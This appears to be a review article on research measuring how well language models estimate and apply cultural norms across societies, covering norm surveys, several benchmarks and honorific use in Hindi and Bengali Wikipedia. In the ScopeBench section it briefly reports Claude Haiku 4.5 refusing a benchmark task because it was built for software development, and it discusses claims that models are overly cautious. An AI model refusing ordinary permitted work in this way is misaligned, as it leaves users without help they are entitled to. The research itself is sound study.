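The survey also asked what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as the main problem with it. People in very different societies gave similar answers: kissing in a job interview is vulgar, laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema makes no sense.

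The norms themselves were also surprisingly similar. Eriksson and colleagues found that ratings varied far more between situations than between societies, so people who move abroad can usually rely on what they learned at home about, for example, whether they may sing in a library. Societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour.

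### What graded ratings add

The etiquette test NormAd accepts only the answers "yes", "no" and "neutral". Suppose people in three countries give singing in a park average ratings of −0.1, 0.1 and 2.3. A yes-or-no label would separate the first two countries, which hardly differ, and group the second with the third, which differ greatly. Some norms also have no right yes-or-no answer. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey in which Americans gave kissing at the cinema an average rating of 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 9, almost exactly the midpoint.

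Using the same scenarios everywhere also makes results comparable across countries. NormAd's items for Egypt and Japan come from different rules, so a model may do worse on one country because its items are harder. But a common list leaves out local customs. Participants in the global survey did not rate leaving food on the plate, for example, or turning down a client's dinner invitation.

### Tight and loose societies

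Twelve of the behaviours and all ten situations came from an earlier study, *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand et al., 2011), which surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003. Its aim was to distinguish tight societies, which have strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, from loose ones, which have weaker norms and more tolerance. Participants rated six statements about their country, such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms". The resulting tightness scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, with the United States at 5.1, Japan at 8.6 and South Korea at 10.0.

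Participants also rated how appropriate 12 behaviours were in 15 situations. Those in tighter nations considered fewer behaviours appropriate (a correlation of .55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). One sentence in the printed article states this result backwards.

Gelfand and colleagues think that war, disease and scarcity make strict norms useful, because people under threat have to coordinate to survive. Nations with stricter norms did tend to have denser populations in 1500 and more territorial threats from their neighbours in the twentieth century. The researchers caution that influence probably runs in both directions.

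Tightness is a useful summary of a society's norms but a poor guide to particular ones. The later survey found that permissive societies are stricter about inconsiderate behaviour, so an assistant that assumed every norm was looser in those societies could give users there bad advice about shouting on a bus.

Because the two surveys overlap, Eriksson and colleagues could also look for change over twenty years. Norms had shifted only slightly, but in the same direction almost everywhere. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 countries of their main analysis, and flirting became less acceptable in about four-fifths of them.

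### Size and pattern

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling used country prompting in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, published in September 2026. They asked each model to estimate the average rating that people from a named society would give a scenario, and to reply with only a number. They asked each question five times and averaged the replies.

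The researchers began with GPT-5. In April 2026, before querying GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they registered predictions that these models would underestimate the differences between societies and would identify those differences better for behaviours people consider vulgar. Both predictions held for all three.

The researchers used two measures to separate the size of the differences from their pattern:

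- Compression is the spread of a model's estimates across societies divided by the spread of the survey means, with spread measured as the standard deviation. A value below 1 means that the model makes societies look too alike.
- Cross-cultural correlation is how closely a model's estimates rise and fall with the survey means from one society to the next. A high value means that the model knows which societies are stricter and which are more permissive.

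They calculated both for each scenario and then averaged over all 150. An invented example with three societies and one scenario, singing on a bus, shows why both are necessary:

| | Society 1 | Society 2 | Society 3 | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey means | −1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Model A | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.44 | −0.11 |

The survey means have a standard deviation of 1 and Model A's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.44, so Model A's compression is 0.44. Its estimates still correlate highly with the survey means because it places Society 1 well below the other two societies, although it reverses their order. Model B gives the same three estimates, so its compression is the same, but it assigns them to the wrong societies. A developer could improve Model A by spreading its estimates further apart, but doing the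 same to Model B would make its errors worse.

### What the four models got wrong

The real models had both problems:

| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | .86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | .83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | .83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | .87 |

On average, differences between societies were less than half as large in the models' estimates as in the survey. The estimates also agreed only weakly with the survey about which societies were stricter. Part of the survey's variation is noise, because some averages come from few people, but correcting for this changes little. The ratio of the models' differences to the survey's rises to between 0.47 and 0.54. The correlations rise to between 0.26 and 0.40 after a further correction for inconsistency in the models' replies.

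The models shrank the differences between countries but exaggerated the difference between a normal and a shocking behaviour. Across the scenarios within a society, they spread their ratings 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did, so a general reluctance to give extreme numbers does not explain the compression between countries. Asking the question more directly or using a scale from 0 to 100 did not remove the compression.

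The results don't show whether the models lack the knowledge or fail to use it when they have to answer with a bare number. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned before answering, had the highest cross-cultural correlations, but this is weak evidence that reasoning helps because the comparison covers only four models. Progress is also hard to judge, because GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the older GPT-5 but ran without reasoning. All four models now have successors, which may do better, especially if they can reason at length or look things up.

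Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation averaged .62 for kissing, .58 for flirting and .42 for cursing, but only .16 for arguing, .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The other models' correlations followed much the same order. The models did best on behaviours that people call vulgar, not simply on those that people disapproved of most or that societies differed on most. In GPT-5's results, this held when the researchers left out any one of the behaviours.

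The researchers suggest that people write more about cultural differences in vulgarity, which gives models more to learn from. This fits Zhou and colleagues' argument that text about culture mainly records what people notice and comment on. Travel writers warn about kissing in public, but hardly anyone compares how acceptable it is to chat in a library in Peru and in Poland. If the explanation is right, a traveller who asks a model about public affection will get better advice than one who asks about phone calls or haggling. The explanation is still only a plausible guess, because it is based on just 15 behaviours.

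### Do models know rich countries better?

The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies. A model can overestimate or underestimate how strict a society is overall, so the researchers first removed that difference. The remaining error correlated at between −.52 and −.77 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

Two features of the survey answers could explain why the models' estimates were more accurate for more developed societies, even if the models know no more about them. These societies tended to have norms closer to the world average, which a model can guess without knowing anything about the country. Their ratings also covered a wider range across scenarios, so models that exaggerate that range come closer to them. Adjusting for both features removed most of the gradient and left no reliable link with development for GPT-5.4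 and Claude Opus 4.6. However, wide-ranging ratings and development are so strongly correlated (.71) that the analysis cannot cleanly separate them.

The researchers also measured how much of each society's departure from the world average a model reproduced, on a scale where 1 is all of it. The models averaged between 0.18 and 0.29 for Western societies, a group that includes all of Europe, and between 0.26 and 0.44 for Asian ones. This is harder to reconcile with a simple Western advantage, because the models came closer to the actual ratings in the West but were no better at reproducing what makes a Western society unusual. Tightness made no dependable difference to accuracy. The pattern may differ for moral values. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports on a study in which models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those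 of others.

### Prompt language, defaults and change over time

The main prompts were in English, although participants had answered in local languages. The researchers therefore repeated the test in the survey language for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. This raised the cross-cultural correlations by .04 to .12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in compression.

To check whether larger differences between countries were also more accurate, the researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each country's own language. The models' estimates differed more between countries than when the prompts were in English, but the extra differences matched the survey better for only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allowed a more controlled comparison, since people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference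 between these two countries, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. Writing to an assistant in Arabic does little to help it tell Algerian norms from Saudi ones.

The researchers also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. Three of the models gave answers closest to the ones they had given for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second. These default answers were not especially close to Americans' survey ratings. When the researchers ranked all 90 societies by how closely their survey ratings matched a model's default answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The similarity to their answers for the United States therefore does not prove that the models follow American norms by default, because their estimates of those norms were partly wrong.

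The models were also not very accurate about how norms have changed. The researchers asked them to estimate norms twenty years earlier and compared the implied changes with the difference between the two surveys. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the direction of change correctly more often than guessing that everything had become more acceptable would (65% against 56%). GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had some success overall, but almost entirely because they correctly estimated that listening to music on headphones had become normal.

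### Better than most people within one country

These results seem to conflict with evidence that models estimate norms better than most people do. Strimling and colleagues used 555 Americans' ratings of 555 scenarios, which combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations. They asked models to predict the average ratings, then compared each model's error with how far each person's own ratings were from the average. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than all 555 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of them, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

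The comparison is not quite fair, because the models predicted an average rating while people gave their own views. An American with an unusual but sincere opinion about singing on buses was therefore counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are reporting what they think the shared norm is. That is probably true for laughing at a funeral, but less so for behaviours people know they disagree about.

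In a later study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing six models with 320 people who also had to estimate the American average. The models were still clearly more accurate than the average person, partly because many people gave extreme ratings even when estimating an average. But people made different mistakes, so combining their estimates cancelled out many of the errors. Combining models helped little because their mistakes were similar, and the best estimates came from combining people with models. Checking one model's estimates against another's is therefore a weak test. Models' mistakes can also be odd. Strimling and colleagues report that GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02 out of 9, while Americans rated it at 7.72.

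The findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of variation. To do well within one country, a model has to rate talking in a park as acceptable and cursing at a funeral as unacceptable, and people nearly everywhere agree about that. A model that gave every country the world average for each of the 150 scenarios would score well within almost any society, but its compression would be 0 and its estimates would not show which countries were stricter. The real models capture some of the differences between countries, but their correlations are also much higher within societies (.83 to .87) than across them (.23 to .33).

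Models' advantage over individual people also shrinks outside the United States. When the 90-society comparison repeated the test against people's own ratings, GPT-5 came closer to a society's norms than 55% of its participants on average, and in one society it outperformed only 5%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 82%. Geography alone does not explain the drop from 97.8%, because the scenarios and rating scales differed from those in the American study and GPT-5 lost accuracy by overestimating how strict people are. Still, the claim that models estimate norms better than most people is much better supported for the United States than for the world as a whole.

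The weak results across countries also do not show that people would do better than the models. The researchers did not ask anyone to estimate the norms of a foreign country, and a typical Swede may be no more accurate than GPT-5 about what is acceptable on a Japanese bus.

### How far to trust the survey

The survey used convenience samples of whoever the local teams could recruit, and on average 70% of a society's sample were students. If Kenyan students differ from other Kenyans, a model's estimates could be accurate for Kenya as a whole and still score badly.

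The samples may account for some of the mismatch, but they are unlikely to account for most of it. The survey also included questions about values, and on these the differences between societies matched those in representative samples from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart fairly well (correlations of .73 to .85). Averages for students alone were almost identical to those for all participants (a correlation of .98), though this is partly because most participants were students. The most useful check was asking GPT-5 specifically about university students, which raised its cross-cultural correlation only from .28 to .30.

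Careless answers are another possible source of error. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed the attention check, and the pass rate varied widely between societies. Eriksson and colleagues found that excluding those who failed did not change their main conclusions about norms. But people who click at random pull a society's averages towards the middle of the scale, which would narrow the range of its ratings. Since that range was one of the features correlated with development, differences in attention could partly explain why models seemed to do worse on poorer countries.

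Averages also hide disagreement. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found in *Whose Norms?* that people's judgements varied too much within a country to support a single national label. Because participants gave their own ratings, the averages could also miss norms that rest on pluralistic ignorance, such as the dreaded client dinners.

The narrow choice of scenarios matters most for an assistant. All 15 behaviours are simple acts such as eating, crying or talking, and none of the scenarios specifies who is senior or who is a guest. A model could estimate all 150 ratings for Japan perfectly and still be wrong about whether a supplier in Osaka may turn down a client's invitation.

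## Tests of whether models apply norms in conversation

People usually ask an assistant for a gift idea or help with an e-mail rather than for a statement of a norm, so the assistant has to recognise when a norm is relevant. A model that correctly answers a question about table manners in Egypt may still advise a user going to dinner in Cairo to finish everything on the plate. Tests such as NormAd ask whether some behaviour is appropriate, which prompts the model to consider the norm. Other tests don't mention the norm and check whether the response respects it.

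### Having the knowledge and using it

Units of measurement clearly show the gap between inferring a user's country and applying its norms, because most countries have a standard answer. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests models on conversations in which a user reveals their country only indirectly, for instance by mentioning a purchase from the French retailer Fnac. The user then asks about a picture, such as what temperature it shows. The model should reply in Celsius to a French user and in Fahrenheit to an American. When asked to name the user's country, models were right about 80% of the time after one cue and almost always after two. They chose the right unit much less often, even though the prompt told them to adapt the answer to the user's background.

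When the researchers told the models to work out the user's country before answering, the gap closed for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and narrowed sharply for the larger open-weight models. Smaller models still fell short. Flash-Lite was the only commercial model tested and is built for speed, so the strongest assistants may have less of a problem. Units are also undisputed conventions. It is harder to say what a good response would be when a test involves norms, and researchers have decided this in different ways.

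### Norms between people and norms for the assistant

*Cultural Compass*, published in January 2026, classifies norms along six dimensions. One of its examples is a Canadian norm against bringing up personal wealth, relationships or political affiliations without invitation:

| Dimension | What it records | The Canadian norm |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural context | The society or group that has the norm | Canada |
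| Situational context | Whether the norm holds generally or only in some situations | Personal conversations |
| Interactional context | Whether it applies between people, between an AI and its user, or both | Both |
| Domain of conduct | Behaviour, belief or language | Language |
| Mode of articulation | Whether the wording describes a practice or prescribes one | Both |
| Basis of adherence | Law or informal pressure | Informal pressure |

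The interactional context matters most for an assistant. As a human-human norm, the Canadian rule should inform the advice a model gives to someone visiting a colleague in Toronto, who should avoid asking what anyone earns. As a human-AI norm, it means that the model should not bring up a Canadian user's own finances or politics uninvited. A model could give excellent advice about the visit and still break the human-AI norm by asking the user how they vote. Many norms apply only between people. An assistant cannot break a rule about restaurant manners, for example, but it can give bad advice about one.

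The same norm may require different behavior from people and machines. *Cultural Compass* cites research in which people relaxed norms of reciprocity when dealing with machines, and notes that people may expect more deference from an AI than from a person. For example, someone might resent a colleague asking about their salary but be happy to tell an AI assistant that is helping with a budget.

The researchers used the classification to build a test with four steps:

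1. Write prompts. For each norm they generated 40, by combining four kinds of request (such as asking for a recommendation), five kinds of scenario, and versions with and without the country's name. In some scenarios the user challenges a human-human norm or needs advice that takes it into account. In others the prompt tempts the model to break a human-AI norm or requires it to uphold one. The fifth kind is a control to which the norm does not apply.
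2. Collect a response to each prompt.
3. Find the relevant norms. An LLM judge picks them from a list, with separate passes for human-human and human-AI norms.
4. Detect violations. For human-human norms, a second judge decides whether the response encourages or justifies breaking the norm. For human-AI norms, it decides whether the model breaks the norm itself.

They tried this on NormAd's norms in May and June 2025, with models that have since been replaced. The table gives the violation rates, where 0.22 means 22%:

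| Model | Human-human, no country named | Human-human, country named | Human-AI, no country named | Human-AI, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Results differed much more between models than between prompts that named the country and prompts that didn't. Naming the country clearly improved only Gemini's advice about conduct between people. Claude's rates rose slightly, but the researchers collected just one response per prompt, so such small changes may be due to chance. All three models had lower rates for Western countries such as Sweden and New Zealand than for China and South Korea.

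These rates are a demonstration of the method more than a measurement, because nobody checked the judges' decisions against those of human experts. The criterion for human-human norms is also debatable, because it requires the judge to record a violation when the model supports a user who objects to a custom, however good the user's reasons. The rates for prompts without a country are harder still to interpret, since we can hardly expect a model to follow an Egyptian norm if nothing in the prompt points to Egypt.

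A further weakness of the human-AI figures is that NormAd contains etiquette between people, and the judge only picked out the rules that seemed to fit an assistant too. For example, no Canadians told the researchers that they want an assistant to avoid politics. The researchers acknowledge that existing collections contain few norms for AI, so the figures measure whether models follow human etiquette, which may differ from what users expect of a machine.

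### Applying several norms at once

Real situations often involve more than one norm. *CultureForest* (June 2026) has 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, each built from three norms in the Cultural Atlas. The three norms share a country and a topic but differ in content, and at least one had to be rated never acceptable to break by all three language models used for the rating. GPT-4.1 then wrote a scene and four options for each question.

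In one scene, a young man who has been studying abroad wants to greet his female cousin at a family engagement party in Kabul. Some of the guests hardly know him. Each wrong option breaks exactly one norm:

| Greeting | Use the right hand | Avoid touching the opposite sex in such company | Don't wink at the opposite sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left-handed handshake | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| A right-handed handshake, then a hand on her shoulder | Kept | Broken | Kept |
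| A raised right hand and a wink | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| A right hand on his own chest and a smile | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The researchers put each question to models in three formats. In the easy format, the model picks the best option. In the medium format, it judges each of the four options separately and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. In the hard format, it writes its own advice without seeing any options, and the researchers score that advice from −100 to 100.

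| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 53% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 51% | 57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 52% | 56 |

*CultureForest* treats the drop after the easy format as evidence that multiple-choice tests overstate models' ability. This is partly true, because comparing the options makes the safest one easy to spot. But the medium format is also much stricter, since a model must judge all four options correctly. A model that judged each option correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right on only 52% of questions. Some of the benchmark's answers are also debatable. According to the Atlas entry behind the Kabul question, friendly touching among family is fine at home, so a model might reasonably accept the hand on the shoulder.

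The hard scores need even more careful interpretation. A small model trained for the purpose marks each response as satisfying a norm, violating it or being neutral. It matched human labels on 81% to 86% of responses from models it had not seen in training. By its count, the leading models violated fewer than 1% of norms. GPT-5.2 was neutral on about a third of the strict ones, and the researchers conclude that models are overly cautious. But a response also counts as neutral if it never mentions the norm. For example, "Put your right hand on your heart and smile" is good advice in Kabul, but it would lose points for not mentioning winking. The results are therefore better evidence that models seldom recommend something offensive than that they are overly cautious.

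To separate knowledge from reasoning, the researchers first tested each model's knowledge of the norms, counting a norm as known if the model accepted it as true and rejected a negated version. They then compared each model's medium-format accuracy on questions where at least two of the three norms were known with its accuracy on the rest. Larger models were more accurate on the questions with known norms. The two smallest Qwen3.5 models were almost equally accurate on both sets, which suggests that they couldn't use the knowledge they had. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the leading models even though it had the fewest known norms by this measure. Its low count may only mean that it was less likely to endorse sweeping statements about a country.

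The researchers also put all three norms in the prompt, so the models did not need to know them already. Accuracy rose, but the ranking of the leading models did not change. These models differed mostly in how well they used the norms, which is consistent with the results on units of measurement.

### Whom a norm binds

A model can know a norm and still be wrong about who has to follow it. *ScopeBench*, from November 2026, contains 3,323 norms. Of these, 2,348 are specific to one of 49 countries and come from residents or existing collections. The other 975 are universal, and come from sources such as human-rights treaties, medical ethics standards and safety tests. The researchers define three scope errors:

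- Scope inflation treats a specific norm as universal. For example, a model might say that nobody anywhere should stand chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, a rule that the researchers trace to Chinese funeral rites.
- Scope deflation treats a universal norm as specific, for example by presenting the ban on torture as one country's custom.
- Scope displacement assigns a specific norm to the wrong country, as if the chopstick rule were Norwegian.

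When 21 models labeled each norm as universal or specific, none mislabeled more than 8% of the specific norms as universal. The share of universal norms mislabeled as specific ranged from 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout to 70% for GPT-4.1. People who labeled a sample of the norms were right 94% of the time.

GPT-5.5 then wrote 5,671 statements, each containing one scope error, and the models had to judge whether each was culturally accurate. GPT-5.5 also graded the responses, counting a response as harmful if it accepted the error or added another. Excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, which often refused the task on the grounds that it was designed for software development, the harmful rate ranged from 29% for o3-mini to 51% for DeepSeek-V3. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32% and GPT-5.4 33%. Six models that had labelled at least 97% of the norms correctly still gave harmful responses to 40% to 42% of the statements.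 Across all 21 models, labelling accuracy and the harmful rate were essentially unrelated (a correlation of .09).

*ScopeBench* presents this as a gap between knowledge and behaviour, but its test of behaviour is another test of knowledge, because the model assesses a statement instead of giving advice. The statements are also less clearly false than the grading implies. If a statement presents honesty as a Peruvian value, a model that calls it accurate is right that Peruvians value honesty and has missed only the implication that others don't. The displacement statements, which move a norm to another country in the same region, can also be true. Japanese people also avoid standing chopsticks upright in rice, so a model that accepted the chopstick rule as Japanese would be correct but marked as harmful.

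The results by type of error fit this criticism. The rate of harmful responses was 2% to 17% for inflation, where the statement is plainly wrong, but 44% to 87% for deflation and 41% to 71% for displacement. Human graders agreed fairly well with GPT-5.5's grades (0.72, corrected for chance), and replacing it with two other judges changed no model's rate by more than six percentage points. These checks support the grading of the responses but do not show that the statements were false.

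The researchers discarded 24% of the candidate norms because too few of the three annotators accepted the proposed label. Many of these norms concerned hospitality, respect within the family or religious diets, where people in many places share a value but express it differently. These cases may offer the clearest lesson, because neither label fits them and an assistant has to deal with them all the time.

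### Writing the norm down first

If models know norms but fail to use them, one remedy is to make them state the relevant norm before they respond. *NORMCRAFT* uses a separate model, the generator, to write down the norms that apply to a request. A second model, the responder, receives the request and those norms and writes the answer. In one example, a user asks for advice about sunscreen, and the added norm leads the responder to recommend suitable clothing as well.

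The researchers trained the generator on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, taken from a dataset by Borah and colleagues that draws on NormAd and a collection based on Wikipedia. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the norms into short scenes of three kinds. For a norm that guests in India wait for the host before eating, the guests might be about to sit down, waiting, or already eating. The generator had to produce the same norm from each scene, which teaches it that a norm can apply whether or not people are obeying it. Of the 610 norms, 340 had all three kinds of scene and the other 270 had only a scene of violation, for a total of 1,290 examples.

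In the main test, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, answered 483 questions from SafeWorld, a set of cultural and legal queries. Coverage is the share of responses that contain at least one claim matching the reference norm. Faithfulness is the share of a response's claims about norms that match the reference norm, averaged over responses.

| What the responder receives | Coverage | Faithfulness |
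|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 52% | 32% |
| Norms from an untrained generator | 73% | 43% |
| Norms from an untrained generator shown three examples | 74% | 49% |
| Norms from the trained generator | 77% | 53% |
| Norms from Claude Opus 5.5 | 84% | 49% |

The responses improved, but most of the gain in coverage came before any training. Having a model write down the norms added 20 percentage points, and training added four more. An untrained generator the same size as the responder reached 75%, so size doesn't explain the success of the larger untrained generator. Letting the responder reason at length before answering raised coverage only to 58%. The gain seems to come from naming the norms, much as naming the user's country helped models choose the right unit.

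In a blind check of 50 of the questions, two people scored the trained generator's responses at 73% for coverage and 46% for faithfulness, against 75% and 48% for the untrained generator with three examples. These differences are well within the margin of error, which casts more doubt on whether the training helps. Both methods clearly did better than giving the responder the question alone.

The trained generator also helped all fourteen responders tested on SafeWorld, and the smallest responders gained the most. None had more than 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so the benefit for a leading assistant may be small. On a second set of questions, based on CultureBank, coverage barely changed. Matching the reference norm also doesn't guarantee that the user is better off, since someone who only wanted to know about sunscreen may not welcome advice on how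 to dress.

### Deciding whose norms apply

To write the right norm, a generator needs information about whose norms are relevant, and *NORMCRAFT* relies on whatever cultural context the request supplies. Human-human norms usually depend on where the user is and whom they are dealing with, so an Australian at a business dinner in Seoul needs Korean norms. Human-AI norms, which cover the assistant's own conduct, depend on the user, and the Australian's expectations of a chatbot stay the same in Seoul. A system that stores a single "culture" for each user will confuse the two kinds of norms.

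A request often indicates which country's norms apply. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) includes instructions for labelling the location in a prompt. A request for a formal e-mail to "my boss in Korea" gets the label Korea, while "Hola, cómo estás?" gets "unknown", because people speak Spanish in many countries. An assistant could sensibly follow the same rule. Even a correct guess from language may be too coarse to help, since models that received questions in Arabic could not reproduce the difference between Algerian and Saudi norms.

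Names are also unreliable cues, since someone called Kim may have grown up in Seoul or in Toronto. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which models tied names to cultural attributes, with especially strong biases for Korean, Indian and Russian culture. Ignoring such cues doesn't make a model neutral, however. When Miao and colleagues gave models no cues, the models most often answered that the user's country was unknown, but the country they named most often was the United States. Qwen3-VL-32B guessed the United States 94% of the time.

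*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses an LLM judge to separate questions that presuppose a particular country or institution, such as one about Japanese inheritance customs, from those that people of any background can answer, such as whether to lend money to a brother. People in different places may answer the question about the loan differently, so an assistant can set out the considerations and leave the user to weigh them, without guessing the user's background.

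Even when a model knows a user's country, it must judge how much weight a norm should have for that person. *CCBENCH* tests this with 60 invented users from six cultures, each of whom follows some of their culture's health-related norms and avoids others. The users reveal this only through past conversations, for example by deferring to their elders, and then ask real questions taken from health forums. Given those conversations, GPT-5.2 accommodated only 6.5% of the norms that users followed, rising to 22% when the prompt listed the norms. For norms that users avoided, it gave suitable advice 52% of the time with the conversations and 47% with no information about the user, so its default advice often happened to suit people who avoided those norms.

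The exact percentages are unreliable, because the LLM judge agreed with each of two human graders on fewer than two-thirds of the responses, and because one answer about a rash can hardly accommodate every norm on a list. The difference between the two kinds of user is still large enough to take seriously.

Borah and colleagues studied the conflict more directly, using scenes in which a personal preference goes against a local norm. In one scene, a guest in India would rather start eating while the food is hot than wait for the host. Mistral-7B almost always chose the norm, while Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini more often allowed the preference. The researchers also asked 200 people in five countries what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. People agreed with one another least about scenes set in their own country, so a model that applies a national norm firmly may sound most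 convincing to people from other countries.

*PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, August 2026) describes a system that drafts replies to messages and can first ask for a missing fact that would change the reply. One component marks each relevant fact, such as the relationship, the audience or the deadline, as observed, inferred or unknown. Another decides whether to draft the reply or ask a question, and it may ask only one. The researchers trained both components on pairs of invented situations that were identical except that one left out a decisive fact. The system learned to ask when the fact was missing and to proceed when it was given, which discourages it from asking about everything.

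Nine Chinese speakers and three Japanese speakers ranked replies to ten situations, each group in its own language. The replies came from PragAlign, the same model with no help, and the same model with a general instruction to consider relationship, channel and tone. The Chinese speakers ranked PragAlign's reply first 51% of the time, against 33% for the general instruction and 16% for no help. The Japanese speakers showed no significant preference, but three people are too few to tell whether Japanese readers differ from Chinese readers.

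A more basic limit of the study is that the raters saw only the finished replies, so they judged the benefit of PragAlign's question without the effort of answering it. PragAlign's replies could also draw on the user's answer, which the other replies lacked. Getting that information is the reason to ask, but it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the user's answer and how much from sorting the evidence.

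For the dinner invitation in Osaka, the client and the setting already indicate which interpersonal norms matter, so an assistant would not need to guess the user's nationality from their name or their Japanese. It cannot tell from the request whether the user has turned this client down before, so it is worth asking.

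## Honorifics and forms of address in text corpora

In Hindi, pronouns and verbs change with the respect a writer shows to the person described. "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* with honorific forms and *vaha chikitsak hai* without them. English pronouns and verbs don't mark this difference. An assistant that is unsure about other norms can ask or avoid the subject, but when it describes a person in Hindi, it has to choose one of these forms. Because the choice appears in almost every sentence about a person, researchers can study it by counting forms in a corpus, a large collection of text.

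### Power and solidarity

The classic account of such choices comes from Brown and Gilman (1960), in *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity*. They studied European languages with two words for a single "you", such as French *tu* and *vous*, and called the familiar word T and the polite one V. In their account, two relations govern the choice:

- Power is the ability to control another person's behaviour, which may come from age, wealth or rank. It is unequal, so the superior says T and receives V.
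- Solidarity is the like-mindedness that comes from sharing, for example, a family or a profession. It is mutual, so two people who are close both say T and two who are not both say V.

Power and solidarity can conflict. A customer has power over a waiter, which favours T, but the two are strangers, which favours V. With a parent, power favours V and closeness favours T. Brown and Gilman found that power usually prevailed until well into the nineteenth century, so people said T to waiters and V to their parents. By the 1950s solidarity had largely taken over. When Brown and Gilman asked foreign students in Boston about six such relationships, only 11% of the French answers, 12% of the German and 27% of the Italian followed the old unequal pattern. Power still mattered mainly in the idea that the older or more senior person should be the one to suggest using T.

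The students were 81 men from upper-middle-class families, and most of the other evidence concerned five related European languages. For Hindi or Korean, the account is therefore more useful as a guide to what might matter than as a rule.

To translate "She is a doctor" into Hindi, a system needs to know the doctor's age and standing and how close the writer is to her. A patient describing a senior surgeon would probably write *hain*, and a mother describing her daughter might write *hai*. For Korean, the system also needs to know who is listening, because *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) explains that Korean marks respect for the listener separately from respect for the person described. In a Japanese email, the addressee's name almost always takes a suffix such as *-san* or *-sama*, according to *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025).

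The English sentence contains none of this information, so the system has to find it elsewhere in the conversation, ask for it or guess. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) reports that systems translating into Japanese often produce text that is too casual or misuses honorifics.

### Honorifics in Hindi and Bengali Wikipedia

In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) examined about 10,000 Hindi and 10,000 Bengali Wikipedia articles, each about a single person, god, animal or fictional character. They chose Wikipedia because they found that Indian-language newspapers use honorifics for nearly everyone, while social media users' choices depend on their mood. Cricket fans, for example, may drop the honorifics for their own players after a defeat. Wikipedia's editing guidelines don't specify when to use honorifics, so its writers follow their own sense of what is appropriate.

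GPT-4o labeled the first paragraph of each article for whether it used honorific pronouns or verbs. It also labeled eight features of the article's subject: type of being, fame, age group, gender, cultural origin, period (before or after 1800), whether they are alive, and whether they are real, fictional or mythological.

Honorifics appeared in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones. All eight features were associated with the use of honorifics. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The table shows some of their coefficients, converted to odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of an honorific are twice as high for the first group as for the second.

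| Comparison | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Famous or infamous | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Over 60 or under 18 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Native or foreign to the language's culture | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Male or female | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Wikipedia uses honorifics for the independence leader Subhas Chandra Bose but not for R. E. Dyer, the British officer behind the Jallianwala Bagh massacre. Neither the Hindi nor the Bengali edition uses them for Lord Lytton, a British viceroy. Malala Yousafzai is given honorifics in Bengali but not in Hindi. Before adjusting for other features, about 82% of Hindi articles on men used honorifics, compared with 68% of those on women. In Bengali, the figures were 88% and 85%.

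In Brown and Gilman's account, distance makes the polite form more likely. A simple reading would therefore predict more honorifics for foreign figures, but they got fewer on Wikipedia. One reason may be that Wikipedia's writers are describing people instead of addressing them.

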